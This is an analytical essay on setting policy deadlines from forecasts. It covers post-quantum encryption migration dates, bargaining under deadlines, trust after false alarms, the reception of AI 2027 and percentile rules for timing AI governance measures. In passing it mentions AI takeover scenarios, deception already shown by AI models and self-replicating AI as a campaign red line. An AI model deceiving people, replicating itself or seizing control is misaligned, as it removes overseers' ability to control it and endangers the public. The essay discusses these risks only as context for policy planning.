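Suppose an agency starts switching at the end of 2026 and finishes at the end of 2030, so y is 4. Its records must stay secret for 10 years, so x is 10. The machine arrives at the end of 2036, so z is also 10. The sum of x and y exceeds z by 4, so the agency should have started at the end of 2022. A record sent in December 2030, just before the agency finishes, must stay secret until December 2040, but a spy who copied it could read it from the end of 2036.

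The next table keeps the four-year migration and changes the arrival date.

| Machine arrives | Longest secrecy the agency can still guarantee | Latest start for 10-year secrets |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2031 | 1 year | End of 2017 |
| End of 2036 | 6 years | End of 2022 |
| End of 2041 | 11 years | End of 2027 |

The first row is plausible. Microsoft and other companies have warned that the machine could appear within five years (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). In the first two rows the agency is late, and all it can do is start at once and protect its longest-lived secrets first. The five-year difference between those rows affects how much it loses but not what it should do.

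Four years is also an optimistic lead time. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft report from the US standards agency NIST, puts the usual time from a new encryption standard to its full use at 10 to 20 years. Companies have to build the new methods into products, and customers have to buy those products and fit them into their networks. NIST published its first quantum-safe standards in August 2024, so at the usual pace the switch would end between 2034 and 2044. If the machine arrives in the mid-2030s, the switch could end too late to protect even data that has to stay secret only briefly.

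For most digital signatures x is close to zero, since nobody can forge one until the machine exists. But for equipment that stays in service for decades and accepts software updates only with an old kind of signature, x is its whole working life. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

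### The official dates

The main American dates come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 22 June. It covers civilian agencies' most sensitive systems. The NSA sets the rules for national security systems, such as classified and military networks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the EU's governments published their own timetables in 2025.

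| Date | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | EU member states | Begin the switch |
| 1 January 2027 | Buyers for US national security systems | Make new purchases quantum-safe |
| 2028 | UK organisations | Find their vulnerable systems and write a plan |
| 2029 | Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft | Finish switching, by their own choice |
| End of 2030 | US civilian agencies | Switch key establishment in their most sensitive systems |
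| End of 2030 | EU member states | Switch high-risk systems |
| 2031 | UK organisations | Switch their highest-priority systems |
| End of 2031 | US civilian agencies | Switch signatures in their most sensitive systems |
| 2035 | All three governments' timetables | Switch the remaining systems, in the EU as far as feasible |

Canada, Australia and Japan have set milestones between 2028 and 2030, according to Coker. NIST will deprecate the old methods after 2030, meaning anyone who keeps using them does so at their own risk, and plans to remove them from its standards by 2035.

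The order justifies its dates by the risk that adversaries are collecting American data now to decrypt later, but it gives no year for the arrival of a quantum computer that could decrypt it. Vought's memo gives only the coming decade, though it also tells agencies to prioritize systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030. That test makes most sense if somebody might be able to read the data by about then. Neither document subtracts a lead time from a forecast, and the choice of round years, 2030 and 2035, suggests that the dates weren't calculated that way.

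Mosca's inequality would not have given officials a usable date anyway, because for long-lived secrets it shows that the right time to start has already passed. The forecast made the switch urgent, but officials had to choose the earliest date that agencies might plausibly meet. In its October report, quoted by Coker, NIST said that the deadlines "leave little margin".

The dates bind agencies more firmly than a campaign's demands bind governments, but the order depends on Congress providing money, and nobody can sue to enforce it. Officials have until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule that would make contractors, who are not yet covered, comply by the end of 2030. Agencies had to submit migration plans by 22 October, one day after NIST approved the final version of the report those plans were supposed to follow.

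### How the dates moved

In 2022 a presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for the whole government. The Hacker News (2026) calculated that the 2026 order brought the dates for the most sensitive systems forward by four to five years. The budget office had 90 days to turn the order into instructions but issued them in two days, so its staff had presumably started writing them earlier.

News reports sometimes describe this as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, which overstates it. Vought's memo has five phases:

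- inventories and plans in 2026–2027
- pilots and early migrations in 2027–2028
- key establishment for priority systems in 2028–2030
- signatures for the same systems in 2031
- everything else by 2035

Officials moved only the part of the schedule where delay would do the most harm. This kept costs down because agencies can make the remaining upgrades during planned replacements of hardware and software.

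NIST then tightened its rules. Its 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker versions of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030. The final report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), supports the June order. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), it deprecates every approved key size after 2030. An agency can therefore no longer delay the move to quantum-safe encryption by switching to longer RSA or elliptic-curve keys.

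Google moved its own deadline for quantum-safe encryption to 2029, earlier than the government's. Companies like Google can update most of their systems centrally, while the government has decades of old equipment, which probably explains the difference.

### The calls for speed in December 2026

On 2 December the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*), but the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch to quantum-safe encryption. British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for faster adoption (Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).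 By 4 December the FBI's cyber chief was also urging companies to prepare (DiMolfetta (2026), in *FBI cyber chief urges firms to prep for quantum-resistant encryption*).

On 3 December, NIST (2026) asked organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned switch, starting with high-risk systems. It also said that re-evaluating existing projections was "both prudent and urgent", given what AI can now do. The June order's dates still stand, but new projections could easily lead to earlier dates.

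Officials had set the dates with a quantum computer in mind, but in December they were hurrying because AI might weaken the old encryption methods without one. Switching to quantum-safe methods works against both threats, because the order defines them as methods that also resist ordinary computers. Planners who had prepared for the threat they forecast were therefore partly ready for one they had not forecast.

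Specialists disagree about how much the NSA knows. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers that the most common elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. If so, replacing signatures can no longer wait, and the extra year that agencies have to do it looks like a mistake. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, the security specialist Ryan Hurst (2026) is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified the stronger methods that the advisory still permits, so their appearance is weak evidence of a new attack. Hurst's stronger point is that nobody has to settle the question to know what to do. Other experts also advised businesses to move quickly, even though they found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark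 confusion*).

Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that after one of that week's results, Anthropic became "somewhat less confident" over the long run in the mathematics behind two of NIST's quantum-safe standards. NIST remains confident in them, and no date moved later. The result strengthens the case for buying systems whose encryption their owners can replace again, which Vought had already asked for in June. Otto also quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's cyber agency, who wants organisations with sensitive data to speed up but recommends a "measured approach" for most others.

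### Why governments got further than they have with AI

Officials could set a date because they knew what agencies had to do by then. NIST had spent about ten years choosing and testing the new encryption methods, starting long before the recent warnings. If it had waited until forecasts shortened in 2025, the standards might not have been ready until about 2035, too late for a 2030 deadline. The early research cost little and made the later deadline possible. AI governance has no equivalent set of finished standards. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because its own standards were late.

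An organisation can also switch to quantum-safe encryption mostly on its own and benefit even if its rivals do nothing. The United States, for example, does not need China's consent to protect its files. The executive order was easier still, since the president was instructing the government's own agencies. A pause in AI training, by contrast, faces the collective action problem that Sundar Pichai pointed out in 2023.

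Switching to quantum-safe encryption too early does little harm. If a code-breaking quantum computer doesn't appear until 2060, agencies will have spent some money and accepted larger keys and signatures, but they will still have working encryption. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports the NSA's argument that delay raises costs and disrupts important systems. No later upgrade can make a stolen secret safe again. Planners can therefore prepare for an early arrival without much regret, which isn't true of a pause in AI training.

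A trigger would not have worked here, because any government that first built a quantum computer that could break current encryption would have good reason to hide it. By the time others found out, that government could already be reading years of stored messages. The same argument applies to some extent to an Automated Coder that a company uses only in-house.

### Where the comparison fails

The switch protects people from a quantum computer without stopping anyone from building one. On the day he signed the encryption order, Trump also signed an order directing a national effort to build a useful quantum computer (Kelley, 2026, *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use*). The two orders don't conflict. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence don't believe that a comparable defence exists, so their deadline has to restrict the builders, including those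 in rival countries. The encryption case doesn't show how to get rival countries to agree to that.

A deadline can also speed up the use of an existing remedy, but it can't ensure that researchers will find a new one. OpenAI could not have worked out from procurement planning whether four years was enough to solve alignment.

It is also too early to use this case as evidence that binding dates work. The first binding date in the United States is 1 January 2027, and the main ones are four and five years away.

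The closest match in AI governance is probably protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from theft. A company can do this without waiting for its rivals, and better security is useful no matter when dangerous capabilities arrive. Thieves also keep the weights they copy, so security added a year later doesn't protect models that have already been stolen.

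## Do deadlines bring agreement, and what does missing one cost?

A president can order federal agencies to change their encryption by 2030, but most AI deadlines are aimed at companies or countries that can refuse. Those deadlines help only if they make the parties more willing to agree. Bargaining experiments suggest they can, if both sides lose something by not agreeing in time. It is less clear how a missed deadline affects trust. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, and researchers disagree about how much harm false alarms do.

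### Bargaining against the clock

In 1988 Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker reported a "deadline effect" in laboratory bargaining. Pairs of people had a fixed number of minutes to agree how to share the chance of winning a prize, and many of those who agreed did so in the last few seconds. Changing the terms of the game affected who got what much more than it affected when people settled. Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. In one sample Williams published in 1983, 70% of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, 13% of them on the day of the trial.

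None of this proves that deadlines produce agreements. When neither side loses anything by waiting, both may gain by holding out, and a pair that settles at the last second might have settled anyway with more time. The experiment in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* put some pairs under more time pressure than others. Opening proposals, concessions and settlements were much the same, but pairs under more pressure failed to agree more often, and fewer of them settled on an equal split. Pressure increased failures most where the first proposals conflicted most.

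Tight deadlines therefore seem to suit parties who are already close to agreement. The United States and China already agree that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, so a short deadline for putting that into a treaty might work. They disagree on international oversight of AI, so a short deadline there would be more likely to fail.

A party can also weaken its position by revealing that its time is short. In a simple model where each side knows only its own deadline, rational bargainers wait until the earlier deadline, and the side that faces it concedes everything. Real negotiators are rarely this extreme, but the logic applies to AI. A government that expects superintelligence in the 2040s can hold out for concessions from one that expects it in 2027. Holding out may be a mistake if the danger threatens both, but a government that doubts the earlier forecast won't see it that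 way.

Uncertainty about the threshold makes agreement harder too. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), where groups of ten people could pay into a common fund to avoid a shared loss. When players knew how much the group had to raise, most groups raised it. When they knew only a range, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. A timeline distribution gives governments the same kind of range, though of dates rather than money. That may be the best argument for naming a single date, although it helps only if governments believe the date.

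### Talks that set their own end date

Diplomats often set themselves a date at the start of negotiations.

| Talks | Date they set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization, Doha round | 1 January 2005 | Never concluded |
| Climate, after the 2007 Bali conference | December 2009, in Copenhagen | A political accord, which the conference only "took note" of |
| Climate, after the 2011 Durban conference | 2015 | Paris Agreement, on time |
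| Iran's nuclear programme | July 2014 | Agreement in July 2015, after several extensions |
| Pandemic agreement | May 2024 | Adopted in May 2025, with one annex unfinished |
| Plastic pollution treaty | End of 2024 | No treaty then, or at further talks in August 2025 |

These famous cases are probably a biased sample, since people forget dull talks that finished on time. They do show that talks can miss a deadline and still succeed, as the Iranian and pandemic talks each did about a year late. Copenhagen and Paris are the most useful comparison, because largely the same countries worked on the same problem to a fixed date. One important difference was that the Paris Agreement let each country choose its own emissions target, which removed one of the hardest disputes. The date gave heads of government a reason to attend, but it could not have settled that dispute.

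A deadline's effect also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Britain and the European Union agreed a trade deal on 24 December 2020, a week before their existing arrangements expired and tariffs would have returned. When the Doha round missed its deadline, by contrast, the old trade rules continued. EU lawmakers faced a cutoff like the Brexit one in July 2026, when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules just before the rules were due to start.

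Most dates for AI agreements lack such a cutoff. If the end of 2026 passes without red lines, companies can go on building as before. Governments that didn't want red lines then get what they wanted, whereas in the laboratory both bargainers lose if they miss the deadline. Macron's suggestion of making market access depend on the Paris principles would help, because a company or country that refused them would lose that access.

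### When warnings prove wrong

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that people will start to ignore them. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Other things equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. Earlier warnings reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms increased them, so the weather service could not reduce casualties just by issuing warnings more or less readily.

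Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found more reassuring results in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio weren't related to their county's actual ratio. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took shelter.

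A ratio that residents don't know seems unlikely to make them ignore warnings. The areas in Simmons and Sutter's study may have differed in some way that its controls missed. But people may tell a survey that they take shelter when they don't, and that error doesn't affect casualty figures.

Laboratory studies avoid both problems but are less realistic. LeClerc and Joslyn asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a recommendation that was sometimes a false alarm. Participants made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, and lowering it slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) emphasised the loss of compliance, which was only part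 of the result.

Changing a forecast damages trust less than getting it wrong. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) gave participants one snow forecast two days ahead and another one day ahead, and asked them whether to close schools. Trust fell when the second forecast differed from the first, but it fell further when the forecasts proved inaccurate. They concluded that forecasters should not stick to an old number for the sake of consistency. In a later experiment, described in *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates* (Burgeno, 2022), revisions raised trust, perhaps because they alerted people to the uncertainty. Showing probabilities also reduced the effect of errors.

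Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether people notice the error. Laboratory participants learn the outcome after every decision, while few residents keep count of their county's warnings. A moderate change in the false-alarm rate may also be too small to have a visible effect. How forecasters express the warning matters too, because a stated probability prepares people for the event not to happen.

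A widely publicized year for the arrival of AI does badly on two of these counts, because everyone can see when the year has ended and headlines usually leave out the probability. Acting on the warning is also far more burdensome than spending a few minutes in a basement. But a tornado warning is one of many, whereas a prediction about superintelligence concerns a single event, so we can't tell from the weather studies how much trust would be lost after one prominent miss.

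### How people received AI 2027

The closest real test so far is *AI 2027*. Its date attracted a lot of attention, and Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read it. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the response was mostly positive and at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The title made people focus on the date more than his team had anticipated. Some readers fixated on exactly 2027, or were annoyed to find that it wasn't the median forecast. Lifland still thought that many had moved in the right direction by taking seriously the possibility that AI could advance quickly.

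When the group published its new model at the end of 2025, newspapers reported a retreat. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The story, which the Irish Examiner carried as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, compared the scenario's 2027 with new dates in the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. It mentioned that 2027 had been only a "most likely" guess, and quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, who said that many others had pushed their dates back as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said the original prediction now seemed too optimistic.

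The AI Futures Project responded on 27 January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It said it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. It accused several outlets of wrongly comparing the most likely year forecast in 2025 with the new model's output, and of attributing that output to Kokotajlo when it used Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of less than three years. *Inc* was further off. Its headline said Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, but in the AI 2027 scenario that happens in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

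The reply is mostly fair. The scenario had stated its uncertainty, and a most likely year isn't a confident prediction. But the group admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and it had chosen the title. The year was also more than an illustration to Kokotajlo, the lead author. According to the group's own record, his median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by November 2020, and 2027 from December 2022 until early 2025. The press was therefore reporting a delay of about three years in a forecast that had previously moved about 40 years closer.

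Readers of the January stories may well have expected further delays. Hohle and Teigen (2015, *Forecasting forecasts*) found in five studies that people see a revised forecast as part of a trend and expect the next revision to go the same way. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland instead moved their dates earlier, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November they moved them earlier again, in an article whose title said the intelligence explosion would probably happen "in 2027 After All". Within ten days, the trade publication Defense One reported that superintelligence might come the following year (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

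The forecasters don't seem to have lost their audience in the meantime. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose dates were the latest in the original project, reviewed the scenario in its April *AI 2027 Update*. The forecasters had moved towards its date of 2032 during 2025, then returned to earlier dates in early 2026. FutureSearch also moved its date earlier, but only to 2031. It was more impressed by events that resembled the scenario than by the forecast year, such as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the hacking skills that Mythos acquired as a by-product of learning to code.

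Critics of the November forecast have also mostly argued about the evidence. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people were changing their forecasts too quickly, though Tadepalli had at first endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic. METR measured the automation of AI research, and Tadepalli points out that this doesn't show whether automated researchers could build AI that beats experts in every other field, where collecting data might hold them back. That objection would apply equally if the forecasting group had never changed its dates. These critics are specialists, though, and may be more forgiving of changed dates than the public.

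### Do near dates persuade the public?

An experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang suggests that forecasting a near date may not win much support for policy. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date at all (UC Merced (2025)). People who read the nearer dates thought automation might come somewhat sooner, but their support for policy responses hardly changed. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon called Americans' beliefs about the risks "stubborn".

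According to ScienceBlog, people who read a prediction for 2060, the most distant date, worried more about losing jobs within the next decade than people who read one for 2026. Menon and Zhang suspect that many found the 2026 prediction hard to believe. If they are right, campaigners who name the earliest plausible year may lose some of their audience. But the survey took place in March 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and an early date might be more believable now. It also asked about jobs, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond to warnings of catastrophe.

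### A missed capability and a missed policy

In the essay that describes Kokotajlo's forecast, Ord warned that a named year may "come and go without incident", and that people who had mentioned it, or their wider community, would then lose credibility. Ord expected some of this in 2027 because so many outlets had reported the scenario as a sharp prediction (Forethought). Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to be more careful about saying things that would discredit them if AI took longer to arrive.

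The warning has become more urgent since November, because Lifland and colleagues now call 2027 probable, whereas in 2025 they called it only the most likely year. If 2027 ends with neither a Superhuman AI Researcher nor a deliberate slowdown, they can't fall back on the answer they gave in January 2026. Their recent success may not protect them either. *Building Central Bank Credibility* (McMahon and Rholes, 2024) found in an experiment on inflation forecasts that people judge a forecaster mainly by its latest results, especially after a run of poor ones.

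A policy can also miss its deadline, and who that hurts depends on who set the date. A government that breaks its own promise is likely to lose credibility, but if it ignores a campaign's demand, the campaign looks weak, even though the forecast behind the demand may still be right. The table shows who is likely to gain or lose when a deadline is based on a forecast.

| | Rule in force by the deadline | No rule by the deadline |
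|---|---|---|
| **Capability arrives as forecast** | Forecasters and governments look right | Forecasters look right; governments look negligent |
| **Capability doesn't arrive** | Forecasters look alarmist, even if the rule caused the delay | Forecasters look alarmist; governments look wise to have waited |

The hacking risk that Anthropic warned about in its 2024 appeal arrived before a federal law did. The red lines campaign is about to miss its policy deadline, though no government has broken a promise. The campaign's forecast for self-replicating AI has not yet been tested.

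The bottom-left case is the most awkward for forecasters, because a successful pause would remove the evidence that anyone needed it. They can protect themselves by making their forecasts conditional on no slowdown, as the AI Futures Project now does, and by predicting intermediate measures that people can check before any pause begins, like those Lifland and Kokotajlo used to grade the scenario.

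Campaigners who borrow a forecast risk being blamed if it is wrong, and they cannot revise it. If 2027 ends and no AI has copied itself across the internet, opponents of the red lines can point to the forecast on the campaign's website. The campaign's other arguments, including the deception that AI models have already shown, would be just as strong, but readers drawn in by the date may no longer pay attention to them.

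## Which point in a forecast should a deadline aim at?

Campaigners who choose a later deadline are less likely to be seen to have set it too early, but the capability is more likely to arrive before their rule does. If a forecast is sound, a deadline at its 10th percentile will be early nine times out of ten, and one at the median will be late half the time. The best choice depends on how much worse it is to be late than to be early, and a short calculation can convert that comparison into a percentile.

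### The percentile rule

Suppose the loss is *a* for each year that a measure is late, from harm it would have prevented, and *b* for each year that it is ready before anyone needs it, from salaries, compliance work and products that people do without. As before, F(r) is the probability that the capability has arrived by date r, which here is the date the measure is ready.

Now imagine putting readiness off by one month. With probability F(r) the capability is already here, and the extra month adds to the harm. With probability 1 − F(r) it isn't, and the extra month saves money. Waiting pays as long as

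b × (1 − F(r)) > a × F(r)

and the best date is the one at which the two sides are equal:

F(r) = b ÷ (a + b)

The calculation works even if the capability may never arrive, because it only compares neighbouring dates. The table applies it to the invented forecast whose median is the end of 2032.

| Cost of a year late ÷ cost of a year early | Percentile to aim at | Date in the invented forecast |
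|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67th | Late 2035 |
| 1 | 50th | End of 2032 |
| 3 | 25th | Mid-2030 |
| 9 | 10th | End of 2028 |
| 19 | 5th | End of 2027 |

The median is the right target only for someone who thinks a year late and a year early are equally bad.

Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will buy one. Weather forecasters use versions of it. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) describes one in which a user pays C for each unit of protection and loses L for each unit of bad weather that the protection doesn't cover. The user minimizes long-run cost by protecting up to the 1 − C/L percentile of the forecast. An earlier deadline gives more protection, so the percentile for a deadline is C/L instead, where C is b and L is a + b. In newsvendor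 experiments, people tend to order too close to average demand. Officials may drift towards the median in the same way, even when they believe that being late is much worse than being early.

The rule gives the readiness date directly. A planner who chose the 10th percentile because lateness is harmful would count that harm twice by also subtracting a safety margin for it. If the lead time is uncertain too, the best start date is the same percentile of the distribution of arrival date minus lead time.

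### When lateness is a single loss

The harm from being late doesn't always build up year by year. With stolen model weights, for example, it comes all at once. So suppose that arrival before readiness causes one loss, B, and that keeping the measure ready costs k a year. Waiting another year saves k but risks B. If h is the chance that the capability arrives during the coming year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, waiting pays while

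h × B < k, or h < k ÷ B

and the measure should be ready by the start of the first year in which h reaches k ÷ B. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues derive the same test for a single decision: someone whose precaution costs a tenth of the possible loss should take it once the chance of the event reaches 10%. Here the planner repeats the test every year.

Forecast tables don't usually list h, but it is easy to work out by dividing the chance of arrival in a year by the chance that the capability hasn't arrived before then. In the invented forecast:

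| Year | Chance of arrival in the year | Chance it hasn't arrived before | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 2028 | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 2029 | 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 2030 | 12% | 80% | 15% |
| 2031 | 10% | 68% | 15% |
| 2032 | 8% | 58% | 14% |

If B is 10 times the yearly cost, the measure should be ready by the start of 2029. If B is 20 times the cost, it should be ready by the start of 2027, which means immediately for a planner deciding at the end of 2026. If B is only five times the cost, h never reaches the required 20%, and the measure isn't worth having. The test assumes that h stays high once it has risen. If h rose for only a year and then fell, the planner would have to add up the costs and benefits over the whole period.

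The two rules can give different answers. Suppose the capability has a steady 3% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it has arrived passes 25% within ten years, so under the percentile rule the measure should be ready by then if being late is three times as bad as being early. Under the single-loss rule, a planner facing a loss equal to ten years of the measure's costs would never act, because the expected loss from waiting another year is always only 0.3 of a year's costs. The percentile rule suits measures that are still useful when late, such as reporting duties, while the single-loss rule suits protection against theft or a ban on building superintelligence.

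### Kokotajlo's distribution and lead times

Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert AI, which Ord described in the March 2026 essay for Forethought, shows how these rules work in practice. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and 27% by the end of 2028, with the median in 2030. By Ord's reading, the chance of arrival was 28% during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still.

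If being late is three times as bad as being early, the target is the 25th percentile, which falls in late 2028. The next table shows what officials could achieve if they started at the end of 2026. The figure for the end of 2029 is interpolated.

| Lead time | Ready | Chance the capability arrives first | Cost ratio that makes this the ideal date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | End of 2027 | 10% | 9 |
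| 2 years | End of 2028 | 27% | 2.7 |
| 3 years | End of 2029 | About 40% | 1.5 |
| 6 years | End of 2032 | About 63% | 0.6 |
| 10 years | End of 2036 | About 76% | 0.3 |

A measure with a three-year lead time, if started now, would be ready a year after the 25th percentile and shortly before the median. To have it ready by the 25th percentile, officials would have had to start in late 2025. They should therefore start now, whether they think being late is three times or nine times as bad as being early. They would have reason to wait only if they thought it less than 1.5 times as bad. With a six-year lead time, they should start now even if they think being early is somewhat worse than being late.

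The ratio matters more for quick measures. If a rule takes one year, officials who estimate the ratio at nine should begin at the end of 2026, while those who estimate it at three can wait until late 2027.

For slow measures, shortening the lead time helps more than debating which percentile to aim at. Cutting the lead time from three years to two lowers the chance of being late from about 40% to 27%. Officials can sometimes do this by splitting off a crude part that works sooner, as in the Plan A scenario, which begins with declarations of chip purchases. In the nearer forecast that Kokotajlo's group gave in November, the 25th percentile falls before the end of 2027, and only measures that take months can be ready by then.

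### One date for each measure

A package of measures with a single deadline will probably be too late for some of them and needlessly early for others, because each has its own threshold, lead time and costs. Sarma and colleagues sort policies in roughly this way. They would plan security and safety measures for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability does far more harm than building test facilities too soon. They would continue public investment in research and training whatever the forecast, because it takes years to pay off and is expensive to stop and restart.

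Help for displaced workers can wait for evidence of job losses, but building the capacity to provide it cannot, because retraining programmes, stronger unemployment insurance and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work. The same policy therefore needs one date for building that capacity and another for starting the help.

The single-loss rule shows why it often makes sense to separate preparation from enforcement. Suppose that being unready would cost 100, that preparation (drafting, testing and training inspectors) costs 1 a year, and that enforcing the finished rule costs 10 a year. Preparation is worth its cost once the yearly chance of arrival reaches 1%, and enforcement once it reaches 10%. In the invented forecast, officials should prepare now and enforce from the start of 2029.

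### Does an early arrival make each measure count for more?

Both formulas assume that a late measure does the same damage no matter when the capability arrives. People who plan AI safety research and careers dispute this, and use "leverage" to mean how much difference an effort would make in a given scenario. If measures have more leverage when AI comes early, a late measure does more damage in those scenarios, and the deadline should move earlier.

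Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, collects the arguments on both sides. Three favour preparing for an early arrival:

- Neglect: few people are working on the problem yet, so each one contributes more.
- Predictability: planners have a better idea of how developers will build the technology, and of the politics around it, if it comes soon.
- Option value: someone who prepares for an early arrival can switch to longer plans if it doesn't happen, but someone who prepares for a late one has no time to switch the other way.

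Of the arguments about careers, the one from option value applies best to deadlines. A safety rule finished for 2028 would still exist in 2035, though officials might have to update it. The argument works less well for anything that takes many steps in sequence, such as some international agreements or building a research community. Delaney accepts that nobody can rush these at the end, so putting them off has a downside too.

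Delaney also notes that if advanced AI is fairly safe on most timelines, the danger may be concentrated in unusually fast ones. The typical catastrophe might then happen at around the 20th percentile of arrival dates, which is the summer of 2028 in Kokotajlo's distribution. But someone who thinks a fast arrival would almost certainly end badly, whatever people did, should prepare for slower ones, where the effort might succeed. The choice between preparing for fast and slow arrivals depends on whether a particular measure could still help in the time available. Preventing the theft of model weights plausibly could, but a research programme that needs ten years couldn't.

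Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a rough research note, disputes the usual preference for focusing on short timelines. It compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world would go on to do well afterwards, so the note gives each author's estimate of the chance, given no takeover, of reaching something close to the best possible future.

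| Full automation of AI research by the end of | First author's estimate | Second author's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The absolute figures differ about fivefold in the first row, but both authors put 2035 some 30–50% above 2027. On the early date, a few people are more likely to seize extreme power during a very fast takeoff. On the late one, authoritarian governments are more likely to lead. (The first author's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which narrows the gap with 2035 a little.)

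This means a project that would lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does more good in the 2027 scenario only if it would lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The authors think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may meet that threshold, but funders probably don't, because large sums take time to spend well. They conclude that work against takeover has the most effect if timelines are two to ten years, and that work on improving the world that follows has the most effect if they are longer than ten.

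The authors warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have reversed the ranking. They also deliberately leave out how likely each scenario is. This matters more now, because something close to their earliest scenario is probable according to the AI Futures Project's November forecast. If 2027 is several times as likely as 2035, a 50% advantage for preparing for 2035 matters little.

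### Weighting dates by the decisions that fall in them

The essay on the blog Multiplier proposes replacing the arrival date with a distribution of important decisions over time. Greenblatt estimates that 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The essay multiplies the first period's share by three, because work done then is more neglected and easier to target, and divides the last period's share by three. After rescaling to 100%, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

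The next table applies the percentile idea to each version, assuming that importance is spread evenly within each four-year period.

| What the planner tracks | First 25% by | First 50% by |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | September 2028 | March 2031 |
| Important decisions | Mid-2030 | End of 2034 |
| Important decisions, weighted by leverage | Before 2029 | Start of 2030 |

The same forecaster's views can therefore support medians almost five years apart, depending on the weights.

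The essay's example is a two-year master's degree that makes someone 40% more effective until 2036, but the same calculation applies to a government choosing between a rule it could adopt now and a better one that needs two more years of drafting. If the years are weighted by decisions alone, waiting gives up the 15% that falls before 2029 and gains 40% of the next 45%, or 18%, so the better rule is worth the delay. If leverage is included, waiting gives up 44% and gains only 17%, so adopting the first rule now is clearly the better choice.

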